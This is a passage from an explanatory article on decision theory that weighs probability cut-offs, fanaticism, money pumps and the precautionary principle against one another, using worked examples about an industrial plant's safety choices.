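She could also accept the cycles. For a carefully built rule such as quantile discounting, they can be very long. Tarsney calculates that someone who ignores differences in probability below $10^{-15}$ can avoid cycles of fewer than $10^{15}$ steps, which would make her hard to exploit. Monton's threshold, about one in two quadrillion, is even lower. But with a threshold this low, the company could not ignore a hazard of one in ten million. A threshold of one in a million would let it ignore the hazard, but the cycles could then be as short as about a million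 steps. Tarsney regards even long cycles as a serious drawback.

He prefers to give up the assumption that a rational person must be able to rank every pair of options. In the table, she might begin with one firm preference, for plan 0 over plan 4, and no view about the other pairs. Each time she chooses one plan over another, she commits herself to ranking it at least as high. She may then move from plan 0 to plan 1, then to plan 2 and plan 3. She must then refuse plan 4, because she has ranked plan 3 at least as high as plan 0, which she prefers to plan 4. She avoids the cycle and the certain loss. What she may choose also comes to depend on her earlier choices, so a person who meets the same plans in a different order can rationally stop at a different one.

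## Arguments for and against any probability cut-off

Every way of ignoring small probabilities has some defect. Defenders can accept such a defect if expected utility theory has a worse one, and they usually point to fanaticism. Philosophers illustrate fanaticism with two imaginary gambles, the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging. Both offer a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, but the player of the St Petersburg game knows the odds exactly, while the mugging victim can only guess them. An argument for ignoring small probabilities may therefore work for only one of the two gambles.

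### The St Petersburg game

In the modern version of the game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes *n* tosses, the player wins $2^n$ dollars. The probability that it takes exactly *n* tosses is $1/2^n$, so each possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expected winnings:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2+\tfrac{1}{4}\times 4+\tfrac{1}{8}\times 8+\dots = 1+1+1+\dots = \infty$$

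By this calculation the player should pay any finite sum for a ticket, although she has a three-in-four chance of winning 4 dollars or less. Doubling a fortune may not double its utility, but the puzzle remains if the prizes are amounts of utility instead of money.

A cut-off leaves only a finite number of terms. With a threshold of one in a million, the player ignores any game longer than 19 tosses, and a ticket is worth about 19 dollars. At Monton's threshold of about one in two quadrillion, it is worth about 50 dollars, and at one in $10^{30}$ it is worth 99, according to Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*. Halving the threshold adds only a dollar, so its exact value hardly matters here.

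An upper limit on utility also makes the sum finite, so the game does not show that anyone needs a cut-off. Kosonen points out that the standard axioms of expected utility theory already require such a limit. A fairly low limit makes a cut-off redundant, but if the limit is extremely high, tiny probabilities can still dominate the calculation.

### Pascal's mugging

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published "Pascal's Mugging" in 2009, drawing on informal discussions by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. A stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion happy days. Pascal doesn't believe him, but if he gives some probability to the claim that the stranger can and will deliver any finite reward, however large, the stranger can keep raising the promise until paying has higher expected utility than refusing.

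In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith (2022) describes a stranger who demands a wallet and claims that he will otherwise order a nuclear strike that will kill billions. If the probability that he is telling the truth is one in a billion, keeping the wallet leads to several deaths in expectation, so expected utility theory requires the victim to hand it over. A cut-off above one in a billion lets her ignore the threat and keep the wallet.

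A common defence of expected utility is that people who follow it will almost certainly do best in the long run, but Kosonen describes a case in which they almost certainly do worst. Every fifty years, Satan offers to toss a biased coin. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain until the next offer, and if it lands heads, he creates an unimaginable number of happy planets. Over a billion years he makes 20 million offers, and the chance that the coin ever lands heads is one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by $10^{100}$ zeros). With enough planets at stake, humanity maximises expected utility by accepting every time, and will almost certainly suffer a billion years of torture. The long-run argument may have merit in ordinary life, but it cannot justify expected utility in the cases where a cut-off matters most.

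### Only one life

Monton defends a cut-off by arguing that, because "one only lives once", a person has good reason to avoid an act that will probably make her life go badly, even if it maximises expected utility.

Rethink Priorities illustrates this reasoning with a choice between 990 for certain and a gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning a million and otherwise a loss of 10. The gamble's expected value is slightly higher, at 990.01. Someone who could take it millions of times should do so, since the rare wins would cover the losses, but someone who can take it only once will almost certainly lose 10.

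This is a reason to care about the likely result as well as the average, but it does not by itself justify a cut-off at one in a million. That cut-off would leave the prize in the calculation, and the gamble would still have the higher average. To reverse the choice, the cut-off would have to be above one in a thousand, which would let the company at the plant ignore quite ordinary accidents.

The argument is also weaker when many people face the same choice. In an example that Rethink Priorities takes from the philosopher Richard Chappell, an asteroid will end all life on Earth unless it is deflected. A billion people can each launch a missile at moderate cost, and each missile has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting it. If everyone launches, the chance of success is about 63 per cent. But anyone who ignores probabilities below one in 100 million counts only the cost of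 her own missile, so nobody launches. Monton has answered a related objection by proposing that people evaluate relevantly similar choices together. Everyone would then launch, but the proposal needs a rule for deciding which choices belong together, much as the five valves example needed a rule for grouping states.

### When the evidence cannot support a number

Chappell thinks it is a mistake to ignore the small probability that a given missile will stop an asteroid, but acceptable to ignore the small probability that a mugger's story is true. Each missile has a known chance of success, whereas the mugger's victim merely cannot rule the story out.

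Rethink Priorities uses this difference to argue that the limits of our evidence justify a cut-off. At a well-regulated casino, a roulette player knows that the chance of red is 18 in 38. At an unfamiliar one, she may think it equally likely that the wheel is fair and that it always lands on black. Her probability for red is then half of 18/38, or about 0.24, which partly reflects her ignorance of the wheel. For very improbable events, we usually lack the evidence to tell a probability of one in a billion from one in a trillion. Rethink Priorities proposes that people may treat such a probability as zero because they have no definite number to calculate with.

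On this account, the threshold is the point at which the evidence is no longer good enough to distinguish between probabilities, so it varies with the evidence and nobody has to pick it arbitrarily. The same principles of rational choice still hold below the threshold, but people can no longer apply them.

The epistemic argument does not apply to the St Petersburg game, where the player knows every probability exactly. It also gives only limited support for treating vague probabilities as zero. Suppose the company at the plant can say only that the probability of the hazard is between $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-7}$. This range includes the break-even point between A (run as it is) and B (run with the safeguard), so the evidence does not settle the choice. Treating the probability as zero would mean choosing A, but the company's inability to tell these numbers apart is no reason to prefer the lowest.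 Weitzman concluded from the same kind of ignorance that the extremes deserve more weight. The argument is more convincing for the mugger, since his promise of a larger reward is a reason to believe him less.

### The price of avoiding fanaticism

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson has argued that fanaticism follows from principles that are hard to reject. Rethink Priorities illustrates his argument with a series of rescues:

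- The first act saves one life for certain.
- The second saves ten billion lives with a probability of 0.999999, which seems far better.
- The third saves ten billion times as many again with a probability of about 0.999998, which seems better still.

Wilkinson's principle of Minimal Tradeoffs holds that there is some proportional loss of probability small enough, and some gain large enough, that trading the first for the second is always an improvement. If we start with saving one life for certain and each trade multiplies the probability by 0.999999, the probability falls below one in a million after about 14 million trades. If every trade is an improvement and betterness is transitive, an act that will almost certainly save nobody is better than saving one life for certain.

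Someone with a cut-off at one in a million denies this conclusion, so she must give up transitivity or Minimal Tradeoffs. If she gives up Minimal Tradeoffs, she must hold that, at the step that crosses the threshold, no number of extra lives could make up for losing a millionth of the probability. Kosonen reports that Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas call this commitment threshold timidity. On this view, a prize with a probability just below the threshold is never better than one with a probability just above it, however much larger the first prize and however close the two probabilities.

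The same jump occurs in the plant example. The company would pay up to about 10,000 for the safeguard if the hazard's probability were exactly one in a million, but nothing if the probability were lower by one part in a billion.

Kosonen shows that a trader could exploit the jump in value at the threshold by charging a substantial fee to raise the probability of a prize from just below the threshold to the threshold itself. Monton suggests gradually reducing the weight of probabilities just above the cut-off, which would lower the fee, but a larger prize could raise it again. A defender could also say that the threshold is vague. Kosonen does not regard the scheme as decisive, since the buyer gets a slightly better chance of the prize for her money. She adds that expected-utility maximisers with unlimited utilities can be exploited in a similar way, because they will accept an almost certain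 loss from Pascal's mugger.

The jump at the cut-off would be easier to defend if there were a reason to put it at a particular probability. One proposal in the risk-management literature is to set the threshold at the background level of comparable risks that people already run in daily life. Critics reply that background risk varies between times and places, and that people do not always ignore it. Smith thinks a decision theory need not supply the number. The threshold can be an input, like a person's utilities, and her judgements about particular cases can guide where she sets it. This answer would give little help to a regulator who has to defend one number to the public.

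### One risk at a time, or all of them together

The main argument against the de minimis principle in Stefánsson and Lundgren's 2020 paper is a dilemma about whether to apply the threshold locally, to each risk separately, or globally, to the total. They argue that the principle either recommends ignoring risks that nobody should ignore, such as someone's certain death, or is unusable for ordinary people with limited information and reasoning power.

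The local version is an extreme form of the problem with the five valves. Suppose a factory has two million valves. Exactly one will fail today, and the failure will kill the same worker whichever valve it is. Each valve has a one in two million chance of failing. A manager who ignores any valve whose chance of failing is below one in a million will ignore all of them, although the worker is certain to die.

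The manager can avoid this by adding up the probabilities first, which is the global version. But an ordinary person faces risks from traffic, food, weather, wiring and other sources, many of which she has never considered. To know whether their total is below a threshold, she would have to identify and estimate the risks that the rule was meant to let her ignore. This side of the dilemma is less serious for an organisation with a limited task. The company at the plant might establish an upper limit for the total probability of an explosion without listing every cause. It would still have to decide whether the relevant total covers one plant, all its plants or the whole industry.

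Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, responded from risk analysis, where practitioners commonly use the principle. They defended it as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) quote this phrase in their reply, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, which clarifies the original argument, including the choice between local and global application.

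A knowledge threshold would presumably let people ignore a small probability only when they have good enough evidence for it. This is almost the reverse of the epistemic argument above, which lets them ignore a small probability because their evidence is poor. It would stop the company from dismissing a hazard based on a guess. But it does not resolve the local half of the dilemma, because the factory manager knows the exact probability for each valve.

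The disagreement is partly about what the principle is for. Ignoring small probabilities could be a useful habit for practising analysts without being a principle of ideal rationality. Stefánsson and Lundgren want to exclude it specifically from the normative theory of decision making.

### Ignoring the abnormal instead of the improbable

Smith agrees that a cut-off based on probability fails, but he thinks a cut-off based on something else can work. In his main counterexample, a friend has a headache. Most people would drive to the pharmacy for painkillers despite a minute chance of killing someone on the way. Almost nobody would get the painkillers by entering an innocent person in a lottery in which one ticket among an enormous number means death. Yet with enough tickets, the lottery is less likely to kill anyone than the drive. A probability cut-off lets people ignore both risks, and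 if the lottery also made the painkillers slightly cheaper, both the cut-off and ordinary expected utility would favour it.

Smith thinks the difference is normality. A fatal drive requires something to go wrong, such as the brakes failing or the driver losing consciousness, whereas the fatal ticket is as normal a result as any other. In his "normic" theory, a possibility is abnormal to the extent that, given the evidence, it would need more explanation than its absence. A very late bus needs a special explanation, such as a breakdown, but a poker opponent's better hand needs none, even if such hands are rare.

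The theory gives each state two numbers, its probability and its degree of abnormality, which is a whole number from zero upwards or infinity. The decision-maker ignores every state above some threshold of abnormality and weights the remaining ones by their probabilities. In the notation of Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, slightly simplified, the value of an act is

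$$NDEU(a)=\sum_{s}\Pr(s \mid \varphi)\,u(a,s),$$

where φ says that none of the ignored states is the actual one. Smith allows people to choose by this value or by ordinary expected utility. Suppose the hazard at the plant arises only if a recently tested valve breaks. The company may then ignore it and choose A, or count it and choose B, but may not choose C (do not run). If the hazard instead occurred whenever the control system drew one particular number out of ten million, the company would have to count it.

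Abnormality does not add up as probability does. The event "at least one of these valves fails" is only as abnormal as the least abnormal failure. If the five failures are equally abnormal, the combined hazard gets the same treatment as each of them, and it no longer matters whether the company merges states before or after screening.

The order of screening and merging can still matter when the causes differ in abnormality. Suppose ordinary wear and a highly abnormal defect would lead to the same loss of ten billion, with probabilities of $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-7}$, and only the defect's abnormality is above the threshold. If the company screens first, it ignores the defect, so A is worth about 99 and beats B. If it merges first, the combined state is as normal as ordinary wear and its full probability counts, so A is worth about −901 and B wins. The company could avoid the ambiguity by always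 describing the states as finely as possible. That policy can delete every state under a probability cut-off, but Smith's theory always keeps at least one state from a finite list, because some state must have an abnormality of zero.

Stefánsson and Lundgren have raised three objections, all of which Smith answers. One is that the theory can permit a dominated act, as with the playground paint. Smith is willing to accept this, because anyone who may ignore a state may also treat two acts that differ only in that state as equivalent. He also suggests repairing the theory by breaking ties with ordinary expected utility. Lexical discounting breaks ties the same way, but under this theory the tie-break never selects a dominated act, because the theory removes the same states from every act.

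They also object that people could ignore abnormal risks that are cheap to prevent or treat, such as diabetes, Addison's disease and hypothyroidism. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. Someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may reasonably book a holiday without considering that she might have Lyme disease. Once she finds a bite or a rash, having the disease would need less explanation, or not having it would need more, and she may no longer be entitled to ignore the risk.

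The remaining objection is that the theory might ignore the worst cases first. Very high levels of radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials release, are both more dangerous and more abnormal than low levels. Smith answers that a high level does not need explaining just because average levels are low, though it would if the materials had passed a thorough test. He accepts, however, that the theory sometimes ignores extreme disasters, and he thinks it should. Otherwise, someone choosing between two grocery shops might have to avoid the nearer one because the route passes some diplomatic buildings, where she could hit an envoy's car and indirectly cause a nuclear war.

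These answers deal with the particular examples better than with the general worry. Industrial disasters usually need a special explanation, and investigators spend years looking for it. But the formula allows an abnormal state to be fairly probable, so a company could in principle ignore a failure it expects once in every hundred plants. Smith permits the use of ordinary expected utility, which lets a cautious company count that failure but does not require a reckless one to do so.

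### Ideal reasoners and real officials

Adler rejects cut-offs for ideal decision-makers on the basis of moral theory. He defines them as people who are fully rational, want to do the right thing and can calculate without effort.

If the official judges policies by their expected effect on welfare, Adler can write the value of any policy *a* in terms of any outcome *O*, such as an explosion:

$$P(O)\,W(O,a)+\bigl(1-P(O)\bigr)\,W(\text{not }O,a)$$

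Here *W* is the expected welfare with or without the explosion. The same formula applies at every probability, so the explosion counts for proportionately less as *P*(*O*) falls, but there is no threshold below which it should be treated differently. A rule that ignores it below some threshold will sometimes select a worse policy, without saving the ideal official any effort. This part of the argument assumes expected utility theory, so it will not persuade Monton or Smith, who doubt the theory because of cases like the mugging.

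Adler's discussion of rights depends less on that assumption. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette with another person for thrills, using a bomb that has a one-in-ten-million chance of exploding, the same probability as the hazard at the plant. If the bomb kills the victim, the player has surely wronged him, however small the risk was. Driving to work also imposes a small risk, but it has benefits. Adler concludes that a believer in rights should weigh the benefits of a risky act against its harms and does not need a cut-off.

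He illustrates this with a polluting process that saves 70 million dollars a year over a cleaner one but causes ten more deaths. If each death counts as a 6 million dollar loss, the benefit is only 7/6 of the harm. Anyone who takes rights seriously would demand a much higher ratio and forbid the process. If the risk were a hundred times smaller and the saving unchanged, the ratio would be about 117, and the process might be acceptable. If the saving were also a hundred times smaller, the ratio would return to 7/6 and the process would again be wrong, even though nobody's risk exceeded one in a million.

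Some philosophers in the contract tradition judge a policy by its worst possible outcome. This "maximin" rule has no cut-off either, since it covers every outcome with a positive probability. At the plant, it selects B.

Adler therefore thinks that only human limitations could justify a cut-off. One limitation is that thinking takes time and effort, but he sees a regress. To learn whether a short cut is worth using, an official would have to know what the full calculation recommends, which takes at least as much work as doing the calculation. The other limitation is that officials may not comply with moral rules. A clear cut-off might restrain a careless or biased official better than an instruction to weigh everything. Adler doubts this too, because a threshold in words such as "very unlikely" is vague, and a numerical one depends on a risk estimate that experts can dispute.

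Smith denies that ignoring small risks is mainly a way of saving effort. He thinks it can be rational even when it saves no effort, because counting the risk of nuclear war would give the wrong answer about the shops. So whether Adler is right about ideal agents depends largely on whether paying the mugger is a mistake.

### Paying to disable the emergency stop

Kosonen argues, without starting from expected utility theory, that people who use a cut-off will pay for something they could have had for nothing. Her example is easy to adapt to the plant.

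Suppose there is no safeguard, and a valve sticks with a probability of two in a million. If it sticks, the company can press an emergency stop and get 0. It can also keep running, with a 49 per cent chance of losing ten billion and a 51 per cent chance of the usual 100. Before the plant starts up, the company compares two plans:

| | Valve works | Valve sticks, running on would be harmless | Valve sticks, running on would be disastrous |
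|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.999998 | 1.02 in a million | 0.98 in a million |
| Keep running regardless | 100 | 100 | $-10^{10}$ |
| Stop if the valve sticks | 100 | 0 | 0 |

With a cut-off of one in a million, the argument proceeds as follows:

1. The company ignores the last column. Keeping running regardless is then worth 100, and stopping if the valve sticks is worth about 99.9999, so it prefers to keep running.
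2. It also foresees that, if the valve did stick, the chance of disaster would be 49 per cent. It could not ignore that, and would press the stop.
3. Unless something prevents it from pressing the stop, it will therefore end up with the plan it likes less, worth about 99.9999.
4. A contractor offers to disable the emergency stop for a fee of 0.00005. The company accepts, because keeping running regardless is still worth 99.99995 after the fee.
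5. The company has now paid for a plan that it could have followed free of charge, simply by not pressing the stop.

The plan to keep running has an expected utility of about −9,700, which is a larger loss than the fee. The deal works because the company's preference reverses once the valve has stuck, which violates the independence axiom. Kosonen finds such violations in all the main versions of discounting.

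A resolute company, which makes a plan and sticks to it, would turn the contractor away and pay nothing. But when the valve stuck, it would have to keep running and accept a 49 per cent chance of losing ten billion. Kosonen thinks no reasonable theory recommends this. In another of her examples, which involves only gains, resolute choice looks harmless because it means keeping a guaranteed good instead of gambling on a better one.

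Far-sightedness does not help, because looking ahead is what leads the company to accept the offer. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has proposed another forward-looking policy, self-regulation, which Kosonen adapts to choices involving chance. Under this policy, people avoid any option that could lead them to a plan they would reject if they could choose directly among all the plans. The company would reject both stopping if the valve sticks and paying to keep running. Declining the offer leads to one and accepting it leads to the other, so the policy does not help the company choose.

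A short-sighted company would decline this contractor's offer because it wouldn't consider what it might do later, but a different contractor could still exploit it. If the plant came with an automatic stop, the company would pay to replace it with a manual one, and then press the button if the valve stuck. It would have paid a fee to end up with the plan it had at the start.

Kosonen also considers a ban on paying for any plan that one could keep for nothing. Suppose the plant has the automatic stop, and the company can pay one fee to replace it with a manual stop or two fees to have no stop at all. The company foresees that it would press the button, so it pays two fees, although it could have got the same result by paying one and not pressing the button. A broader ban on paying more than necessary for a plan blocks this too. But that ban seems arbitrary, because it forbids an overpriced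 plan while allowing one that the company ranks even lower. It also fails if the contractor changes the probabilities very slightly, so that the plan on sale is no longer exactly the one available for less.

A defender could reply that the company could never really have kept running without paying, given what it would do if the valve stuck. Kosonen answers that the company's preferences are at fault, because a company with different preferences would have had that option. The case is troubling even without a fee, because the company would still let the contractor disable its emergency stop.

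Kosonen notes that money pumps can also exploit expected-utility maximisers whose utilities have no upper limit, because they violate versions of the independence axiom that cover infinitely many outcomes. Exploiting the company, however, takes only three states and a single offer.

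## Removing every option that could end in catastrophe

A company that distrusts probability cut-offs could drop the de minimis rule and keep only the precautionary screen, which removes every act with any chance of an outcome worse than −1 million. In the plant example, the safeguarded plant and the idle one both pass this screen because neither carries any risk of catastrophe, but real options are rarely that safe.

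### When no option passes

Suppose the safeguard fails one time in a hundred, so B (run with the safeguard) has a $10^{-9}$ chance of losing ten billion. Suppose also that closing the plant leaves the region short of electricity, so C (do not run) has a $10^{-11}$ chance of an equally large loss through a long blackout. B still has the highest expected utility, at about 80, compared with just below zero for C and about −900 for A (run as it is). The precautionary screen removes all three options because each could end in catastrophe.

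In *Precautions & nature*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the strongest forms of the precautionary principle incoherent. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* illustrates this with climate policy. If governments don't cut emissions, many people will probably die, but cutting them might cause economic changes that harm many others. A strict principle therefore forbids both. In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) describe a more extreme version, in which either taking a day off work or not taking it might somehow start a world war.

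Sandin and colleagues reply that no authoritative statement of the principle requires action without any particular evidence of a hazard. The best-known statement, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is much weaker. Where serious or irreversible damage threatens, it only bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It doesn't determine which option the company should choose. For those who want a rule for choosing, Sandin and colleagues suggest either requiring a certain degree of evidence before the principle applies, or applying a de minimis limit first.

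### A limit that settles the choice

The de minimis limit does make the screen usable. It also largely determines the answer:

| De minimis threshold | Options that pass the screen | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-11}$ or lower | None | None |
| Above $10^{-11}$, up to $10^{-9}$ | C | C |
| Above $10^{-9}$, up to $10^{-7}$ | B and C | B |
| Above $10^{-7}$ | A, B and C | A |

Each of the three options is chosen at some threshold. If the possible loss were ten trillion instead of ten billion, closing the plant would have the highest expected utility, but the table would stay the same.

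Sandin and colleagues expect a defender of precaution to set the limit lower than other people would, though they don't propose a figure. The "non-detectability view", which Stefánsson and Lundgren discuss, doesn't need one. It treats a risk as negligible if science could never establish afterwards whether the harm had occurred. This might suit a slight increase in cancer cases. But everyone would notice an explosion or a long blackout, so the risk of either could never be negligible, and the screen would again remove every option.

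### Peterson's impossibility result

The company could instead compare the options' chances of catastrophe and avoid the more dangerous ones. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argued that this fails too, four years after he had helped to defend the principle. He proved two theorems. The more powerful one shows that no rule of choice can meet all of these conditions:

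- **Precaution:** If one act is more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, the decision-maker should prefer the safer act, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad, that neither is negligibly unlikely, and that the difference in likelihood is large enough.
- **Archimedes:** If a non-fatal outcome becomes more likely relative to a better non-fatal one, some non-negligible reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
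- **Dominance:** If one act's outcome is at least as good as another's in every state, the decision-maker does not prefer the other act.
- **Total order:** Preferences are complete, asymmetric and transitive.

"Fatal" here means only "worse than some cut-off", like the constant *c* in the precautionary screen. The decision-maker needs to judge which outcomes are more likely, but doesn't need numerical probabilities. Peterson considered this version of the precautionary principle so weak that none of its defenders could reasonably reject it.

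To illustrate the conflict, suppose a company can run a machine at four settings. Higher settings make a good year (worth 100) more likely and an ordinary year (worth 90) less likely, but they also raise the chance of an explosion with a loss of two million.

| Setting | Chance of a good year | Chance of an explosion | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1 in a million | 88.5 |
| 1 | 35% | 2 in a million | 89.5 |
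| 2 | 65% | 3 in a million | 90.5 |
| 3 | 95% | 4 in a million | 91.5 |

Suppose the company thinks a difference of three in a million calls for precaution, but a difference of one in a million does not.

1. At each step up, the company accepts the extra risk in return for a better chance of a good year. It therefore ranks setting 1 at least as high as 0, 2 at least as high as 1, and 3 at least as high as 2.
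2. By transitivity, it ranks setting 3 at least as high as setting 0.
3. An explosion is three in a million more likely at setting 3 than at setting 0, so precaution requires the company to prefer setting 0.

If a single step already counted as a large enough difference, the conflict would arise at once, without transitivity.

Peterson's other theorem concerns a stricter principle, under which two acts are equally good whenever they are equally likely to have a fatal outcome. Suppose two plans each have a one in 100,000 chance of a fatal accident, which would probably kill ten people under the first plan and a thousand under the second. The principle implies that the plans are equally good, although anyone would prefer the first. A defender can avoid this theorem by not requiring such plans to be ranked equally.

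### Boyer-Kassem's reply

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepted the proof of the main theorem but rejected its premises. His objection to Archimedes starts from Peterson's own account of precaution, which says that some outcomes are so bad that people should avoid them even if that means giving up enormous benefits. Someone who believes this has no reason to accept that a better chance of an ordinary good can make up for a greater risk of catastrophe. Boyer-Kassem therefore takes the theorem to show that precaution conflicts with a condition its defenders never held, not that it is incoherent.

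He also argued that Peterson's principle misstates precaution, because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. In his example, a nuclear plant is leaking and a repair team can try either of two methods. To put figures on it, suppose the first method would kill the team in any of five situations, each with a probability of 1 per cent, and the second would kill it in a single situation with a probability of 3 per cent. Under Peterson's principle, the first method is better because 1 per cent is less than 3 per cent, even though its total risk is 5 per cent.

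This is the five-valve problem again. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, gives the usual answer that the company should merge the five situations, since each method has the same result in all of them. He concedes that this doesn't work when the fatal outcomes differ, and suggests applying the principle only where each act has a single possible fatal outcome. Those cases are enough for an impossibility result, because a general principle with a false implication for simple cases is itself false. The theorem therefore withstands this objection better than the one about Archimedes.

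Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that the theorem applies only when the decision-maker can list the outcomes that Peterson's conditions compare. Some of the best-known cases for precaution were surprises. Nobody had listed ozone damage as a possible effect of chlorofluorocarbons, or a human brain disease as a possible effect of mad cow disease. Stefánsson accepts this limit but adds that nobody has yet formulated a plausible and precise rule for such cases, precautionary or otherwise. In a second reply to Peterson, Boyer-Kassem maintained that the principle had not been shown to be incoherent.

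### Trading catastrophic risk for ordinary goods

The philosopher Daniel Steel, who defends precaution as a rule of choice, objected to the Archimedes condition for a different reason. If the company can only sort outcomes into categories such as "good" and "poor", and evidence into "strong" and "minimal", it has no basis for saying which benefit *exactly* offsets a given increase in risk. Stefánsson therefore replaces exact compensation with a weaker condition, which requires only that a benefit at least make up for some non-negligible increase in the risk. His proof has the same form as the chain of settings above, but it doesn't use Dominance and needs only the transitivity part of Total order.

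He thinks any good rule for public policy must allow some trades of this kind. Many scholars have warned that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, yet most people who know of the warnings still support AI research because it could reduce traffic deaths and improve medical diagnoses. He doesn't think incommensurable values rule out such trades either. Even when two goods lack a common measure, so that no amount of one exactly equals any amount of the other, a great deal of one can still be clearly better than very little of the other.

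Instead of comparing risks, a defender could set a fixed ceiling on the probability of catastrophe. If the ceiling is three in a million, the company may move up to setting 2 but not to setting 3. This rule is compatible with transitivity, but once the risk reaches the ceiling, it forbids any further increase, however large the benefit. Stefánsson shows that the rule has another problem even for defenders who accept this consequence.

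Suppose a regulator of farm chemicals sets a ceiling of one in a million on the chance of an environmental catastrophe. Twenty chemicals each carry a separate risk of one in ten million, don't interact, and have benefits that justify this risk. The regulator approves each of them, but together they carry a risk of about two in a million, so the same ceiling forbids using all twenty together. This violates what Stefánsson calls sub-alternative dominance. The principle says that when the parts of a plan don't affect one another, someone who ranks each part at least as high as the matching part of another plan should rank the whole plan at least as high too. To avoid the conflict, the regulator would have to consider together every chemical that anyone might ever submit for approval. The version of the rule that compares differences in likelihood has this defect and also violates transitivity.

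### Deep uncertainty and values that resist comparison

Peterson assumed in his theorem that people can rank all their options. Boyer-Kassem doubted that anyone could extend the theorem to incommensurable values, since this would mean reformulating both Archimedes and the ordering condition. Stewart (2024) extended it in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*. He describes only which options in a given list are acceptable, without assuming that these verdicts come from a ranking. He also allows for decision-makers who can't say which of two events is more likely.

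Precaution here means that an option is unacceptable relative to another if it is sufficiently more likely to lead to an equally bad catastrophe. Stewart's version of Archimedes requires only that the riskier option still be acceptable in at least one pair. The two conditions contradict each other without any assumption about transitivity, completeness or dominance.

The result is so general because its premises are now very simple. Precaution forbids ever accepting a sufficiently greater risk of catastrophe, and Archimedes allows it at least once. This supports Boyer-Kassem's suspicion that the two were in conflict from the start. But it also means that defenders of precaution can't avoid the conflict by calling the options incommensurable, because an option can be acceptable even if nobody can say whether it is better or worse than the alternative. They have to reject every option that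 carries a sufficiently greater risk.

The four settings show what each way out would involve:

| Condition to drop | Who favours or describes this | Setting the company chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution as a rule of choice | Peterson and Stefánsson | 3, by expected utility |
| Archimedes, with no trades at all | Boyer-Kassem, on behalf of defenders of precaution | 0 |
| Sub-alternative dominance, and trades at the ceiling | A defender of the fixed ceiling that Stefánsson describes | 2 |
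| Transitivity | None of these philosophers | None, since the preferences form a cycle |

Peterson would still keep precaution as a rule about what to believe. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, this includes preferring false alarms to missed dangers. Steel thinks Stefánsson's results clarify which principles of standard decision theory and cost-benefit analysis a defender of precaution must reject.

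Stewart suggests applying trade-offs first and precaution second. The company would start with Levi's E-admissibility test, which keeps any option that is best under at least one estimate of the probabilities. From those options, it would then choose the one whose lowest expected utility across all the estimates is highest. Paul Bartha and his co-authors instead propose the reverse order, in which the company first avoids catastrophe and then maximises expected utility.

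At the original plant, the order matters if every estimate of the hazard is so low that only A passes the trade-off test. Stewart's procedure then selects A, while a company that first removes every option that could end in catastrophe chooses B. If the estimates run from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-7}$, both A and B pass the test. A's expected utility could be as low as −900, while B's is always 90, so both procedures select B.

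Boyer-Kassem and Duchene (2023) developed the catastrophe-first approach by giving each outcome several utilities, ranked by priority. Catastrophes of an incomparable kind come first. Ordinary expected utility is a special case of their model. In the simplest version, any difference in the chance of catastrophe takes priority over all ordinary goods. With the imperfect safeguard described earlier, the company would therefore close the plant and give up about 80 to reduce that chance from one in a billion to one in a hundred billion.

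### Unproven threats and far-fetched ones

Most of these defenders want a lower limit on probability, known as a de minimis rule, but such a rule is hard to reconcile with the purpose of precaution. Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, ask how the two can be combined. Precaution is meant to justify action against unproven threats, while the de minimis rule lets people ignore far-fetched ones, and many threats are both unproven and far-fetched.

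One answer is that precaution depends on the strength of the evidence, while the de minimis rule depends on probability. This often works. Carter and Peterson give the example of a weakly justified belief that some activity has an 80 per cent chance of wiping out a species of salmon. The threat is unproven, but its probability is far above any de minimis limit, so precaution can apply. They also mention certain food additives with a lifetime cancer risk of one in 19 billion. If the evidence for that figure is good, a regulator can ignore the risk without ignoring an unproven threat.

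The answer fails when the estimated probability is tiny and the evidence for it is weak. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a substance will cause cancer at one in a billion, but is only 1 per cent confident in this estimate. Carter and Peterson argue that she faces a dilemma:

- If she multiplies the two figures, she gets $0.01 \times 10^{-9} = 10^{-11}$. The less she trusts her estimate, the smaller the risk appears, which is the wrong way round.
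- If she sets a separate threshold for each, small differences in confidence have absurd effects. Suppose she ignores risks below one in a million if she is at least 95 per cent confident. She would ignore a risk of nine in ten million held with 95.1 per cent confidence, but not a risk of one in a billion held with 94.9 per cent confidence.

The first half of the dilemma depends on an incomplete calculation. The analyst also has to include the 99 per cent chance that her estimate is wrong:

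$$P(\text{cancer}) = 0.01 \times 10^{-9} + 0.99 \times r$$

*r* is the average probability of cancer if the estimate is wrong. If *r* is one in ten thousand, the total is also about one in ten thousand, and it rises as her confidence in the estimate falls. Carter and Peterson consider calculating the probability that the substance is *safe* instead. This gives the result they want, but they find it ad hoc. Both calculations agree once the missing term is included. The difficulty is that the analyst may have no good figure for *r*, especially in the unsettled cases where people want a precautionary principle.

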